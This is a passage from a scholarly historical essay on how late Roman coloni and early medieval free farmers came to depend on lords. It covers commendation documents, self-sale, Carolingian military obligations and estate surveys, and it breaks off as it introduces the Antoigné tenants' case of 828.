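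Sirks and the sceptics agree that most Roman farmers were not registered coloni, but they disagree about whether those who were registered shared a definite legal status. Sirks has the better case for Justinian's reign, because Justinian wrote of the registered colonus as a type and asked what difference there was between him and a slave. The doubts of Carrié and Grey are more convincing for the early fourth century, because there are few laws from that period and their wording is uncertain.

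### Coloni under the new kingdoms

In the west the colonate outlived imperial rule but lost its connection with the poll tax. Coloni appear in twenty sections of the Edict of Theoderic, a law code that the Ostrogothic king probably issued in Italy around 500, and their condition doesn't depend on tax in any of them. Sirks thinks the change came from how later readers understood four laws that western emperors issued between 419 and 452 on recalling coloni and on who could claim their children. These laws left out the poll tax because other laws covered it, but later readers took the four on their own and concluded that descent alone made a colonus. He dates the shift to around 468 or, more probably, 476. By 506 the compilers of the Visigothic king Alaric's law book were explaining Constantine's law of 332 as if it concerned a status people were born into.

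Coloni in Italy were worse off than before. A landowner could now move them to other land, put them to work in a town, or sell them without land, if he had a written deed. They faced death for suing him or testifying against him. He could not recall a woman who had stayed away for twenty years, but he could still claim the children she had borne in that time. The Edict sets no such limit for men. In Gaul, model documents from Angers and Sens show that the thirty-year limit was still in use.

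Churchmen routinely dealt with coloni. In his will, Remigius, bishop of Reims, left some to his church and freed others. In 538 a council at Orléans barred slaves and coloni from church office unless a will or a deed had released them. The evidence for Spain is thinner, since the Visigothic kings did not mention coloni in their own laws. But in 619 bishops meeting at Seville quoted a secular rule that coloni must stay on their land, and used it to argue that priests must stay in their posts.

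By the eighth century these categories were harder to tell apart. In 739 a rich landowner in Provence named Abbo left his estates to the monastery of Novalesa, and several clauses of his will list slaves, freedmen and coloni without distinction. Sirks observes that it mattered little to Abbo which of them tilled a field, although the workers' status was important to them.

### From coloni to serfs

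Clyde Pharr, who translated the Theodosian Code into English, wrote that binding farmers to the land established rural serfdom in western Europe (quoted in Pearse 2009, *The signs of ruin in the Theodosian Code and Novels*). Scott's translation of Justinian's Code implies the same by rendering *colonus* as "serf" throughout. Hoffman rejects this account as reading history backwards from a known outcome.

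Like later serfs, coloni inherited their condition and could not leave. Sirks adds that in both periods the status of either parent could decide the child's. But he suggests only that coloni settled on dependent farmsteads may have been a model for later serfdom. Similar rules can have separate origins, because any lord short of labour had reason to claim his tenants' children.

Historians also lack evidence that the coloni continued as a group. Nobody knows how many there were in Ostrogothic Italy. Sean Lafferty's study of the Edict concludes that most rural dependants there were unfree by the sixth century, but Sirks replies that the Edict did not need to mention free tenants, because existing law already covered them. The historian T. S. Brown also finds that by the ninth and tenth centuries the word *colonus* in Italy described what a man owed for his farm and no longer his personal status.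 The tax registers of Roman Gaul and Italy are lost, so historians cannot trace families from them to the tenants whom the Carolingian abbeys listed.

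## What people promised when they commended themselves

Roman emperors had set how much control a landowner had over his registered coloni. In the Frankish kingdom, a free man who wanted a lord's support agreed the terms directly with the lord, and scribes kept model documents for recording them. The best-known model for commendation is number 43 in an eighth-century collection from Tours. White (1965) prints it in English in *Documents of Continental Feudalism*, and *Fórmula de encomendación I* is a Spanish translation.

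### The Tours document

The man begins by telling the lord that, as everyone knows, he cannot feed or clothe himself. He has therefore asked to commend himself to the lord's protection, and the lord has agreed. This opening created no duty, and it may be a conventional plea of the kind Rio distrusts.

The lord must give the man food and clothing, but only "as far as I shall merit by my services". The document doesn't specify how much, or who judges what the man has earned, so in practice the lord decided. On a strict reading, a man too old or ill to work earned nothing but still had to stay.

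The promise of protection is even vaguer. The document mentions no particular danger and nothing the lord must do about one, so the Tours man could count only on what his lord was willing and able to do for him. A seventh-century form in White's collection, by which a Frankish king took an armed follower into his bodyguard, is much more definite. The follower swore loyalty with his hands in the king's, and from then on anyone who killed him owed 600 solidi, three times the fine for killing an ordinary free Frank.

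The man promises service that suits a free man, though the document specifies no tasks or number of days. This condition mattered mainly because it ruled out treatment that some model documents for self-sale allowed, such as beating or selling him. He would have had to enforce it himself, by persuading a public court that his lord was treating him as a slave.

He also gives up any power to leave the lord's protection as long as he lives. Whichever side tries to break the agreement owes the other a sum in solidi, which the scribe would fill in. The penalty is the same for both, but a man who could not buy food could not pay it. He would have fallen into debt, and unpaid debt was one of the usual reasons for self-sale. Even if he paid, the agreement stayed in force. It lasts for the man's life, not the lord's, and the model has no clause on what happened if the lord died first or whether the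 man's children owed anything.

Finally, the two parties sign two copies. Sirks, in *Dependencies in the Formulae in the Frankish Kingdom*, argues that putting oneself under another's power was not valid without such a document. Two models from Angers deal with people who had won their release but whose original deed nobody could find. An official gave them a new document, which cancelled the old one if it turned up. A commended man with his own copy could likewise show that he had promised only a free man's service. Rio thinks that deeds mattered less in the long run, because courts in the surviving disputes over labour relied mainly on witnesses to a family's past service. If so, the second copy was most useful in the man's own lifetime.

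### Land given and received back

A family that owned land could offer it as well as labour. In a precarial grant, the owner gave land to a lord, usually a church, and received it back for use on set terms. White prints two models from the first half of the seventh century, both for married couples with whole estates. The couple may not sell any of the land or let it lose value, but they keep the use of it until both have died. The church then takes it back, with every improvement, without going to court or asking the heirs. In one model the couple must renew their letter every five years, presumably so that nobody could later mistake long possession for ownership. In the other they keep the right to free slaves on the land for the good of their souls.

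A couple with their own tenants and slaves did not need saving from hunger, but the arrangement still left their heirs worse off, much as similar arrangements had left farmers' sons in Salvian's Gaul.

Some donors received extra land. In another model from the Tours collection, translated in *Tours 38 (deu)* (Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt, 2023), an abbot lends a man church land for life, and the man pledges land of his own in return. He may not sell either property. Each year he pays silver for the church's lamps at its saint's feast. If he pays late, he must formally promise to pay, but he keeps the land. Both properties go to the church when he dies, but a man with no children to inherit his land could benefit greatly from the arrangement.

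Because the donor stayed on the land, the church had to worry about enforcement, especially when a ruler was involved. In 743 the Frankish rulers took over church estates to support their army, on precarial terms and at a rent of twelve pence a year for each estate. The church was supposed to recover an estate when its holder died, unless the ruler ordered a renewal.

People with no land could ask for a precarial grant too. In a model from Visigothic Spain, which appears beside the Tours text in *Fórmula de encomendación I*, a man tells a lord that he has run from place to place looking for food without finding enough. His plea is almost the same as the Tours man's, but he asks for land to farm and gets it. In return he promises to give a tenth of his produce every year, as was the custom among coloni, never to cause the lord trouble, and always to be ready to serve and defend him.

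### Freedom as security for a loan

A person could also borrow money against his labour. In number 38 of the Angers collection, a man receives a loan and, in place of a pledge, hands over half of his free status. He will do whatever lawful work the lender sets him on an agreed number of days each week, and he owes a fine if he does it badly or not at all. When he repays the loan, he gets his bond back and is fully free again. In another Angers model, the borrower serves for a fixed number of years.

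Outright self-sale went further. In a model document from Sens, a borrower who cannot repay gives his creditor the same power over him as over slaves born into the household, including the power to punish, exchange or sell him. In another from the same region, a horse thief submits to the horse's owner to escape the death penalty. A prisoner at Clermont-Ferrand, without money or goods, offers his body and his status to whoever will buy him out. His deed is called a *carta patrociniale*, from *patrocinium*, the term for late Roman patronage.

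Sirks argues that people who made these agreements remained free but came under another person's authority, as coloni did, even when the wording suggests slavery. His main evidence is how the agreements ended. A borrower at Angers was free once he had repaid the loan and recovered his bond, whereas under Roman law handing back a contract could not by itself restore a slave's freedom.

This is convincing for the Angers loans but less so for the self-sale from Sens, which expressly allows the creditor to sell the man. Sirks wonders whether similar words in an Angers model described a real power or only stressed that the creditor's authority was complete. Some rulers had also abandoned the Roman rule on which his contrast depends. In the late seventh century the Visigothic king Ervig allowed people who had sold themselves to repay the full price and become as free as before, and a Frankish church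 council mentions people buying themselves back in the same way. So being able to undo an agreement does not prove that someone had remained free under it.

The models show that legal freedom and the freedom to leave were separate. The Tours man kept his free status but could not leave his lord for the rest of his life. The Angers borrower gave up half of his free status but could leave as soon as he repaid a fixed sum.

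Many borrowers could probably never raise that sum. Rio notes that unpaid loans could make temporary service permanent, and suggests that some may have been sales from the start. Calling a sale a loan may have made it easier to negotiate details such as the number of working days.

### People who gave themselves to a church

Italian and Bavarian charters record actual agreements between people and churches, and Rio uses them to show how widely the terms could differ. In all the cases below, people gave themselves to a church, sometimes along with property.

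| Who and where | What they brought | What they received or kept | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubaldinus, Farfa in central Italy, 772 | His property | Clothes and shoes | Service, and 20 solidi if he tried to leave |
| A rich widow and her daughter, Farfa, 778 | A large amount of property, including a church | Nothing specified | No service, and no penalty for leaving |
| A miller, Farfa, 788 | His skill | Half the income of the abbey's mill, and the right to dispose of his property at death | Work at the mill |
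| Two men, Lucca, eighth century | Their property | Nothing specified | One solidus a year |
| Perahart, Freising in Bavaria, 818 | His property | Food and clothing | Service |
| A landowner, Farfa, 1004 | Land, apparently with a church and a watermill, and half his movable goods | The other half of his goods | Service as a *servus* |

Ubaldinus asked for the same clothes and shoes "as the other brothers", which meant being treated like the monks, though the penalty clause shows that he was not quite one of them. The widow's agreement is hard to describe as submission, and Rio suggests that she mainly wanted the abbey to represent her in legal business.

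Religious language makes some of these agreements hard to classify. New monks spoke of giving themselves into service, and Rio thinks people entering ordinary service at Farfa copied their words because a gift of oneself sounded more honourable than a sale. In Bavaria a nobleman named Lantfrid gave himself and his property to the diocese of Salzburg. He might have been seeking a patron, a military lord or a religious life.

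Aistulf, king of the Lombards in Italy, gave some protection to people who had offered their service freely. Under a law of 755, a lord could not keep a volunteer merely because he had already served for thirty years, provided that all the volunteer's relatives were free. Valentinian III, by contrast, had used thirty years' residence to bind a runaway colonus to his new landowner. Aistulf's law did not protect a man whom a court had handed over for theft. It mentions service to officials and other men but not to churches, so it is unclear whether Ubaldinus could have used it.

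### Leaving a lord

Frankish rulers issued their own rules about leaving a lord, in written orders called capitularies. One from Aachen, which *A Source Book for Mediaeval History* (Thatcher and McNeal, 1905) dates to between 801 and 813, forbade a man to leave his lord once he had received as little as one solidus' worth from him. He could leave if the lord tried to kill him, beat him with a club, violate his wife or daughter, or take his inherited land.

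In 816 Charlemagne's son Louis the Pious issued a longer list for vassals. A vassal could leave if he proved that his lord had done any of the following:

- tried unjustly to reduce him to servitude
- plotted against his life
- committed adultery with his wife
- deliberately attacked him with a drawn sword
- failed to defend him when able to do so.

Two of these wrongs bear on commendation. If a man had promised a free man's service, the ban on reducing a vassal to servitude protected him from a lord who later demanded more. The duty of defence made protection a condition of the tie, whereas the Tours document does not. A lord who was too weak to help his vassal, however, had not breached this duty.

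Louis's three sons added to these rules at Meersen in 847. Each free man in the kingdom was to choose whatever lord he wished, either a king or one of the kings' followers. Nobody was to leave his lord without just cause, and no other lord was to take in a man who had done so, except as earlier custom allowed. The first rule could be an order that every free man have a lord, or a promise that nobody would force a particular lord on him. The kings also required men to follow their lords to war, so they may have cared more about raising armies than about letting men choose their lords.

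The wording of these rules does not clearly exclude farmers. The Meersen text covers every free man, and *"Feudal" Capitularies*, in the Internet Medieval Source Book, prints the order of 816 under the title "Concerning Freemen and Vassals". A small farmer could easily have received a solidus' worth of help, and he was at least as likely as a warrior to suffer a beating or lose his inherited land. But the vassal of 816 has "commended his hands" to his lord, a gesture best known from the ceremonies of warriors and dukes.

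The main difficulty for a farmer would have been proving that his lord had wronged him. A capitulary of 829 barred free men who lived on a lord's land and had none of their own from acting as witnesses, although they could support another person's oath. Neighbours who had seen how a lord treated his people were often in that position. Kings also granted some churches immunity, which kept public officials from entering their land to try cases. In 811 poor men complained that bishops, abbots, counts and their officers had taken their property. A count presided over the public court in his district, so a man wronged by a count might have to bring his complaint to that same count.

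The model documents for disputes over coloni support the same conclusion. Sirks describes two, from Angers and Sens, in which an abbot heard the case with the help of the monastery's advocate. At Angers, the defendant could clear himself by swearing before twelve men that he had lived as a free man for thirty years without performing any service. A commended man who had served openly could not truthfully swear this. At Sens, twelve relatives could clear a defendant by swearing to his free descent, which would have helped a commended man more.

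Some people who defied a lord succeeded. *Beyond the Monastery Walls* is a study of lay people in these model documents, and its 2022 chapter on the unfree finds that they ran away, sought help against their lords from other powerful people, and contested their status, often with success. A commended man who was still legally free should have been in a better position. The kings at Meersen forbade lords to take in other lords' men, which suggests that some lords were doing so. A farmer who wanted to leave probably had a better chance if he found a second lord who needed workers than if he sued over one of the five wrongs.

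### How much choice people had

Rio explains the variety of these agreements as the result of bargaining. On her account, free status was one asset among several, and like a field or a vineyard, people could sell it, pledge it, hand over part of it, or keep it if they had enough else to offer. Lords wanted land, labour and skills, so a person who could supply more of these could ask for better terms. The historian Dominique Barthélemy had already found skilled workers and officials among the people who gave themselves to Marmoutier in the eleventh century, and Rio extends his argument back to the sixth.

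The older view is that need left such people no real choice. The title of legal historian Detlef Liebs's 2001 article on the subject means "slavery from need". Rio agrees with him that self-sale was common but disagrees that it was a sign of permanent social crisis. She suspects that historians have read modern ideas about freedom into the past. Kant thought that no rational person would give up his freedom, and John Stuart Mill accepted laws against selling oneself into slavery. Readers who share these views tend to assume that anyone who sold himself must have been compelled to.

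Her best evidence is the way scribes wrote about poverty. They gave it as the reason for very different deals, as in the two agreements from Sens in which one starving man borrows and the other sells himself. In two Visigothic models, both men claim to be poor and have only their labour to offer, but one sells himself and the other becomes a colonus with land to farm. An Angers model for self-sale was written for a couple who owned a house, land and a vineyard. Italian documents generally do not mention poverty, although some of the people in them asked for food or clothing. Mentions of poverty are therefore better evidence of how scribes drafted documents than of how hungry a particular person was, including the man in the Tours document.

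Hunger was a conventional reason for giving up freedom, but it could also be the true one. Frankish kings had to make rules for people who sold themselves during famines. Pippin ruled that a wife could not leave a husband who had sold himself, because she had benefited from the price. In 864 Charles the Bald urged those who could afford it to buy starving people as an act of charity. He let those who were bought redeem themselves on favourable terms and forbade anyone to sell them abroad. He also addressed buyers who might refuse to pay for a free man unless they could keep him as a slave for ever. In England, around 1050, a woman freed people "whose heads she took in exchange for food in those evil days". These people may have had some say over the terms, but they could hardly have refused to make an agreement.

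The bargaining thesis is also difficult to test. The documents seldom show how strong each side's position was, so Rio often has to infer a strong position from good terms. Where we can see what people owned, the pattern is uneven. The rich widow and the miller at Farfa did well, as the thesis predicts. The landowner of 1004 had far more to offer than most people, but he still became a *servus*. He may have valued the abbey's protection or prayers above his legal status. That would support Rio's broader point that people took a practical view of freedom, but it would also mean people in a strong position did not always choose to stay free.

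According to the review *Rio, Slavery After Rome* (2018), Rio's later book shows that lords bargained from a stronger position than their dependants, and that captives from outside could negotiate very little. Vlassopoulos (2020), in *Recent books on ancient slavery, II*, adds that people with few assets to bargain with could end up in much the same condition as ordinary slaves. The review *Rio, Slavery After Rome, 500–1100* puts more weight on the lords' side, describing unfreedom as a strategy landed elites used to control land and labour.

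This makes Rio's account more compatible with the older view than it first appears. Need could force a person to seek a lord while leaving some of the terms open. How many were open depended on what else he had and whether another lord would take him. Rio is right that the agreements were too varied for a single story of desperate people surrendering everything, but nobody can say what share of them came from real hunger, because the wording that might have shown this was conventional.

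The two sides kept negotiating after they had made their agreement. Vlassopoulos explains that landlords classed tenants as unfree partly to strengthen their bargaining position. In theory a lord could demand unlimited work and dues from an unfree tenant, and he could use that claim to make the tenant accept higher dues. A tenant with a recognised free status could resist more easily. The Tours man had kept that status, but he had promised never to leave, so he could not threaten to go elsewhere if his lord asked for more.

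## How lords made independence costly

The man in the Tours document needed food and had little but his labour to offer. A farmer with an allod could usually feed himself, so he had less reason to accept a lord's terms. But in 811 Charlemagne's officials recorded complaints that powerful men were using military service to ruin farmers who refused to give up their land. Free men owed this service to the king, and some of these powerful men helped to organise it.

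### How the king called up farmers

Charlemagne planned at least one campaign almost every year. Renard (2009), in *La politique militaire de Charlemagne et la paysannerie franque*, reconstructs how he recruited small landowners to fight. From 807, officials assessed each man's property in mansi, units of farmland that averaged about 15 hectares but varied with the quality of the soil. Under the rules of 808, a free man with four mansi equipped himself and went in person. Men with less formed groups that held four mansi in total and shared the cost of sending one member. A man with three mansi went with help from a man who had one, while two men with two each, or four men with one each, sent one of their number.

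Even when several men shared the expense of a recruit, he was expensive to equip. He brought enough food for three months beyond the frontier, and enough weapons and clothing for six. A capitulary in De Re Militari's *Charlemagne's way of raising troops* lists his equipment as a lance, a shield, and a bow with two strings and twelve arrows. Campaigns took place in summer, when there was the most work to do on his farm.

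The count, or sometimes a royal envoy, had the final say over which member of a group went. In 807, partners with equal land were supposed to send whoever was better able to go, but neither set of rules made them take turns. Four equal partners taking turns would each have gone to war one year in four, but a count could send the same man every year without obviously breaking the rules.

Some officials also charged for exemptions that men did not need. In 808 Charlemagne ordered his envoys to investigate cases in which counts or their officers had made men pay for permission to stay at home, even though the men had already paid their share of a partner's equipment.

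### The complaints of 811

The memorandum of 811 lists the reasons men gave for neglecting their military duties. De Re Militari's *Three capitularies detailing military affairs in the Carolingian Empire* prints it in P. D. King's translation and suggests that it was a basis for discussion at an assembly in Boulogne that October.

The poor men said that when one of them refused to give his allod to a bishop, abbot, count, judge or hundredman (a count's deputy), these men looked for ways to harm him. They made him go to the army "on every occasion" until he was so poor that he had to hand over or sell his land. Neighbours who had already handed theirs over stayed at home undisturbed.

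In this complaint the lord offered relief from a danger he had created. Salvian had accused the leading men of Gaul of doing much the same with taxes. Military service was especially useful to the lord because the farmer did owe it, so he could object to how often he was summoned but could not claim that the summons was illegal. The memorandum does not explain how a bishop or abbot could have him called up, but they probably needed a count's cooperation.

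Lords had several ways to keep their own people at home. In 811 the emperor allowed each lord to leave two men behind. According to a list of discussion topics from about 818, printed by Renard, immunity completely excused free men who lived on church land and had none of their own. A farmer who had given up his land might also no longer own enough to belong to one of the groups of 808.

Other men in the memorandum used lords to avoid serving in the king's army. Some said that they could go to war only with their lords, who were staying at home. Others commended themselves to particular lords because they knew those lords would not be going. These men seem to have compared lords before choosing one, which fits Rio's picture of commendation as a bargain much better than the case of the farmer whom a count ruined does.

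The counts, for their part, complained that people disobeyed them, claimed to answer only to the emperor's envoys for the army fine, and were taking more of their business to the envoys. A farmer could therefore bypass the count and appeal to an envoy, at least when one was in the district.

Other orders support the accounts recorded in the memorandum, although men accused of avoiding service had good reason to blame someone else. In 802 Charlemagne instructed his envoys to deal with judges who oppressed poor free men over army service. In 864 his grandson Charles the Bald forbade counts and other officials to take free Franks' property or horses by force or trickery, because the victims could then no longer serve. Kings are unlikely to have kept addressing an abuse that did not exist, but their orders do not show how common it was.

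In 811 Charlemagne's government was strong enough to call up farmers across much of Europe. The farmers in the memorandum were in trouble because officials could use the government's demands against them. This differs from the textbook account, in which people turned to lords when public order collapsed.

### The army fine

A free man who ignored a summons to war owed an army fine (*haribannus*) of 60 solidi. An order for Italy in 801 describes this as the law of the Franks. The penalty for deserting the army was death. At the prices Renard collects, a cow cost two solidi, so the fine was worth about 30 cows. An average horse cost ten solidi, and a horse with full armour and weapons cost 36 to 40.

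*Charles the Bald and the small free farmers, 862-869* (Gillmor 1996) describes the heribannum, the fine for failing to answer a summons to the army, as originally one that only a rich man could afford. Charlemagne introduced graded penalties in 805, but at Boulogne in October 811 he again required the full 60 solidi.

Under these rules, a man who could not pay had to give himself to the ruler as a pledge and live in servitude until the fine was paid. The rules do not specify how much of the fine a year's work paid off, so he might never have been freed. If he died in servitude, the rules explicitly protected his heirs, who kept their freedom and their inheritance and owed nothing towards the fine. The borrower at Angers had also pledged his freedom until he paid a fixed sum, but he had agreed to do so, whereas here the ruler imposed the pledge as a penalty.

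Charlemagne also tried to stop counts from profiting directly. His envoys, rather than the counts, now collected the fine. They could take gold, silver, cloth, weapons, horses and livestock, but not land or slaves, so a count could not use the fine to seize an allod. But a farmer who had lost his oxen might still have had to sell his land soon afterwards, and the count still received a third of every fine in his district.

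Under another rule, a free man who had not gone to war with his lord that year owed the full fine, but if his lord or count had left him behind, the lord or count paid it. No fine was due for the two men each lord could excuse, provided he gave their names to the envoys. Keeping a third man at home would have cost him 60 solidi. If the envoys enforced this, lords would have had much less to offer men who wanted to avoid the army. But nothing in the Boulogne rules stopped a count from sending the same farmer to war every year, the practice the poor men had complained about.

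### Giving up land or freedom to avoid service

Renard argues that before 807 Frankish farmers owed military service because they were free, whether or not they owned land. He finds support in how men tried to escape service. Laws up to 807 describe them trying to change their personal status, while later laws describe them giving away their land.

In 805, Charlemagne required free men to get his permission before they entered the service of God. He had heard that some did so to escape the army or other duties to the king, and that people had tricked others into it to get their property. An Italian order from about the same period deals with men who tried to leave the army by making themselves slaves. Advocates, who handled legal business for churches, helped them.

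By 825 landowners in Italy were giving their property to churches and renting it back, an arrangement much like a precarial grant. The emperor Lothar, Charlemagne's grandson, ruled that they still owed military service while they held the land. Counts could enforce this by acting against the land, even if the church had immunity. Lothar applied the same rule to land that laymen had acquired and let the former owner use. If a free man gave himself into service as a trick, the lord who accepted him had to perform the man's public duties.

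Lothar said that these landowners were acting to avoid their duties and not because they were poor. The memorandum of 811 gives almost the opposite account, in which officials had ruined farmers on purpose. Each version suited the people who gave it, and both could be true, whether of different landowners or even of the same one. A farmer who had watched a count ruin his neighbour might hand over his own land while he could still get good terms, and under Lothar's law he would look like a prosperous man dodging the army.

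### The sworn league of 859

Farmers could also try to protect one another by forming sworn associations, which contemporaries sometimes called guilds. Members swore to help each other. Oexle (1982), in *Conjuratio et ghilde dans l'Antiquite et dans le Haut Moyen Age*, follows Marc Bloch in contrasting this oath between equals with a vassal's promise to obey a superior.

Frankish rulers distrusted such oaths. In 779 Charlemagne banned them, but he let people make unsworn agreements to help each other after a fire or shipwreck or in poverty. In 821 Louis the Pious ordered lords in Flanders and other coastal districts to stop their unfree dependants from forming sworn leagues. A lord owed 60 solidi if one of his people joined a league after hearing of the ban. Oexle, in *Conjuratio und Gilde im frühen Mittelalter*, thinks the members were organising against Viking raids and that their lords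 had tolerated or even supported the leagues. He rejects the common view that the leagues were revolts against the lords.

Viking attacks were much worse by the 850s. The *Annals of St-Bertin*, a West Frankish chronicle, describe the raids year by year. According to extracts printed by Fordham University, Danes sacked Orléans in April 856 and left without meeting opposition. Others entered the Seine that August, plundered towns, monasteries and villages, and spent the winter at Jeufosse, near the river.

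Under the year 859, the annalist reports that common people living between the Seine and the Loire swore an oath together and fought bravely against the Danes on the Seine. He adds that because they had formed their league incautiously, "our more powerful people" easily killed them. The killers were therefore Franks, but the annalist does not name them, explain their motive or say how many died. "Incautiously" could mean that the members lacked permission or had organised themselves badly. He calls the members *vulgus promiscuum*, a mixed crowd, so some may have been unfree.

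Oexle places the league among the local associations that people formed to defend themselves as royal government weakened. His list of bans shows that sworn leagues had been illegal for 80 years, which may be one reason for the killings. The killings may also have been political. Gillmor notes that magnates were in revolt against Charles the Bald from 858 to 861, and either side might have feared a crowd of armed men bound to each other by oath.

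The league's offence was probably that it fought the Vikings outside the control of the king and his counts. Kings did want ordinary people to fight invaders. In 864 the people of Flanders resisted a Viking fleet, and the annal Renard cites for this mentions no punishment. In the same year Charles's Edict of Pîtres ordered everyone to come to the defence of the country.

The annal contains no evidence that the powerful Franks killed these people to keep them dependent on lords, but their neighbours would have learned from the killings that joining a league could be as dangerous as facing the Vikings. People still formed leagues. In 884 King Carloman forbade villagers to form guilds against robbers and told them to take their complaints to the priest or the count's officers, though some of the farmers of 811 had complained about such officers.

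### How many farmers lost their land

The German historian Eckhard Müller-Mertens argued in 1963 that Charlemagne tried but failed to protect small and middling landowners from the powerful. His main evidence was that Charlemagne kept sending envoys with orders to stop the same abuses. He took the repetition to mean the earlier orders had not worked, and concluded that many free landowners became poor.

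Renard reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks the reform of 807 and 808 increased the burden on farmers between the Loire and the Rhine. Before then, he suggests, kings seldom called up poorer farmers except in an emergency. But around 800 conquest gave way to the defence of long frontiers and coasts, which took more men for longer periods, and there was less plunder to attract volunteers. The reform gave the men who chose recruits power over small landowners, some of whom gave up their allods to escape. Renard calls the social effects obvious, though impossible to measure.

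In May 2026 the military historian David Bachrach rejected this whole argument. He points out that capitularies recorded decisions about particular problems in particular places. If envoys dealt with an abuse in one county and others dealt with the same abuse elsewhere two years later, the second mission does not show that the first failed. He also thinks Müller-Mertens started from an outdated belief that kings and nobles were always in conflict. Most specialists now see them as partners, with the king as the senior partner.

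Bachrach's criticism of the argument from repetition is sound, but he does not discuss the memorandum of 811, which is a different kind of evidence. It records a complaint that had reached the court, describing how officials forced a man to give up his land. Bachrach accepts that powerful men abused free landowners and that reports of this reached the emperor. He objects to the claim that it happened on a large scale, and neither the memorandum nor the later laws can settle that.

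He also argues that no figures support the claim. The great estate surveys list the tenants of churches and leave out people who owned their own land. This is a serious problem for Müller-Mertens and Renard, but also a problem for Bachrach, because if no source counted independent landowners, the lack of figures cannot show that their numbers held up.

Bachrach is less fair to Renard, whom he calls Renaud. He quotes Renard as admitting that "data is lacking for the ninth century", and accuses him of filling the gap with twelfth-century documents from around Mâcon in Burgundy. In Renard's 2009 article, the remark about missing data concerns a much narrower point, that many poor landowners probably also rented a plot from a larger landowner. Renard cites Mâcon as a later parallel for that practice, not as proof of a general crisis. Bachrach may have been thinking of a 2006 essay by Renard,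 which he also lists.

His strongest evidence is that kings kept calling up small and middling landowners until long after the end of the ninth century. The Edict of Pîtres supports him. As Gillmor explains, Charles the Bald still expected small farmers to pool their resources, with up to four equipping a fifth. Those too poor for this worked on bridges, town walls and marsh crossings, or stood guard. They did not owe the army fine, which applied to men who could have served but did not. Gillmor suggests that a man whose group kept choosing him might pay the fine to stay at home and keep his farm.

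This evidence shows that small landowners did not disappear under Charlemagne. It is much weaker evidence that few of them lost their land, because a king could still call up those who remained after many others had lost theirs. Renard also doubts that Charles could enforce his edict, which partly repeated his father's orders.

Historians do not know how many farmers served. Renard sets out two extreme views of the size of Charlemagne's armies: Timothy Reuter thought they had a few hundred warriors at most, while Bernard Bachrach considers 20,000 to 25,000 normal. Renard himself thinks that 10,000 was possible and that the largest campaigns may have involved more than 20,000 people, including those who did not fight. If Reuter was right, few farmers can have faced the choice described in 811, but many more could have if the armies were as large as Renard thinks possible.

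Free men could also keep serving the king after becoming dependent on a lord. In 862 Charles began a fortified bridge at Pont de l'Arche to keep the Vikings out of the upper Seine. The builders were free farmers too poor to serve in the army, and Gillmor thinks most of them were dependants of nearby church estates. They were still free in law and owed the king work, so a list of people who performed public service would have included both them and farmers who had no lord.

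## How one person's agreement bound the children

A free man could depend on a lord and still be free in law, as many of the bridge builders at Pont de l'Arche probably were. His children's freedom was less secure. The man in the Tours document promised service only for his own lifetime, and nothing in it bound his children. But a son usually grew up on the lord's land and took over his father's work. If he later claimed to be free, a court would ask what his parents had done for the lord.

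### Why the children had less to bargain with

Someone who sold or gave himself to a lord could hold out for acceptable terms. His children were dependent before they could negotiate anything, and Rio thinks this left them closer to people from old slave families than their parents had been. The Angers couple who brought a house and a vineyard avoided a common clause that let the lord treat new dependants like his other *servi*. Their children could not offer the house and vineyard again, because the lord already had both.

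At the monastery of St Gall, even donors of fairly large gifts mentioned that their heirs might one day become unfree. The Englishwoman who freed people she had taken in exchange for food also freed their children, "born and unborn". Rio suggests that freeing the children may have been part of the original understanding, though the woman could equally have decided on it later. Where parents had secured no such promise, each generation may have had to argue over its terms again, with the lord claiming more and the family admitting to less.

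When one parent was free and the other was not, the child in many places took the mother's status. On the estates of Saint-Remi at Reims in the mid-ninth century, according to Devroey, the child took the worse of the two. If a quarter of a village's men and women were unfree and people married without regard to status, a quarter of the children would be unfree under the first rule and seven in sixteen under the Reims rule. Under the Reims rule, the share would rise again in the next generation. Real villagers did pay attention to status when they married, so the change would have been slower, but the rule could only move families from free to unfree.

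### Parents' service as evidence

Because few people kept documents, courts sensibly relied on witnesses to a family's past service, but this favoured the lord. Neighbours could remember that a man's father had worked for the abbey every week, but they were much less likely to know that the father had agreed to do so only for his own lifetime, or on condition that he remained free.

Rulers also treated status as a matter of family history. Between about 803 and 813, Charlemagne issued an order at Thionville about coloni and serfs whose former lord found them living on someone else's estate. It required them to return to the place where they had first lived, and required officials to investigate their status and that of their relatives (translated in *Carolingian Capitularies on Serfs & Coloni, 803-821*, Internet Medieval Sourcebook, 1998).

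The Courtisols case of 847 is the clearest example of proof by ancestry. According to the judgment, translated in Turbulent Priests' *The village in crisis*, the case began with a rumour about seven people descended from two women, Berta and Avila. Seven very old men testified that a lord had bought the women, and the accused accepted their evidence.

Several of the accused held land jointly with free tenants, which may be why they thought they were free. The translator asks who started the rumour, and suggests that a faction in the village may have used the archbishop against neighbours who had risen too far. The judgment does not identify who sold Berta and Avila. They may already have been slaves or may have sold themselves, but two generations later this made no difference to the outcome.

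### Putting status in writing

Witnesses died, so lords also recorded dependent families in estate surveys. The bishop of Marseille's survey of 813–814 listed tenants' sons and daughters aged three to ten and counted nursing babies. It marked people who had left without permission as ones to claim in court. Devroey thinks the ages helped the bishop's managers plan who would take over each farm. At Courtisols, the surveyors named unfree children as well as their parents, so that nobody could repeat the claim of 847.

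A survey that left out the children's names was still useful to a lord, because a local inquiry could trace a family forward one or two generations from the adults listed. Lords also answered complaints about status or dues by threatening to read the old surveys aloud.

Later scribes used the blank spaces in these books to record new claims. In the late tenth century, one of them added a note to the survey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés about two brothers at Antony, south of Paris. One brother, Guntfred, was the abbey's mayor there, and both prided themselves on being noble. Abbot Walo, who died in 979, declared them serfs and made them pay chevage, a yearly payment per head. Guntfred had two sons and seven daughters, and the scribe noted that one daughter, Ermintrud, had also paid chevage. Other scribes wrote family trees of unfree women at Antony on the back of the same leaf. The note gives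 only the abbey's side, but it shows how a man's payment could become evidence of his daughter's status.

A survey could also protect people. The one at Courtisols listed women whom a charter had fully freed, together with their children, so that nobody could challenge their freedom. It also recorded what each holding owed, which tenants could in principle use against a lord who demanded more. In 828, however, a survey worked against a group of tenants in a dispute about dues.

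### Antoigné and Mitry

The tenants were coloni from Antoigné, an estate of the abbey of Cormery, near Tours. Four of them, Aganbert, Aganfred, Frotfar and Martin, went with some fellow tenants to the palace of Chasseneuil in Poitou, where King Pippin of Aquitaine was hearing cases. Nobody disputed that the men were coloni. They complained that the abbot and his officers were taking more in rent and produce than they owed, and more than their predecessors had paid. Carolingians Are Cool's *From the sources 5* (2022) prints the judgment in English.

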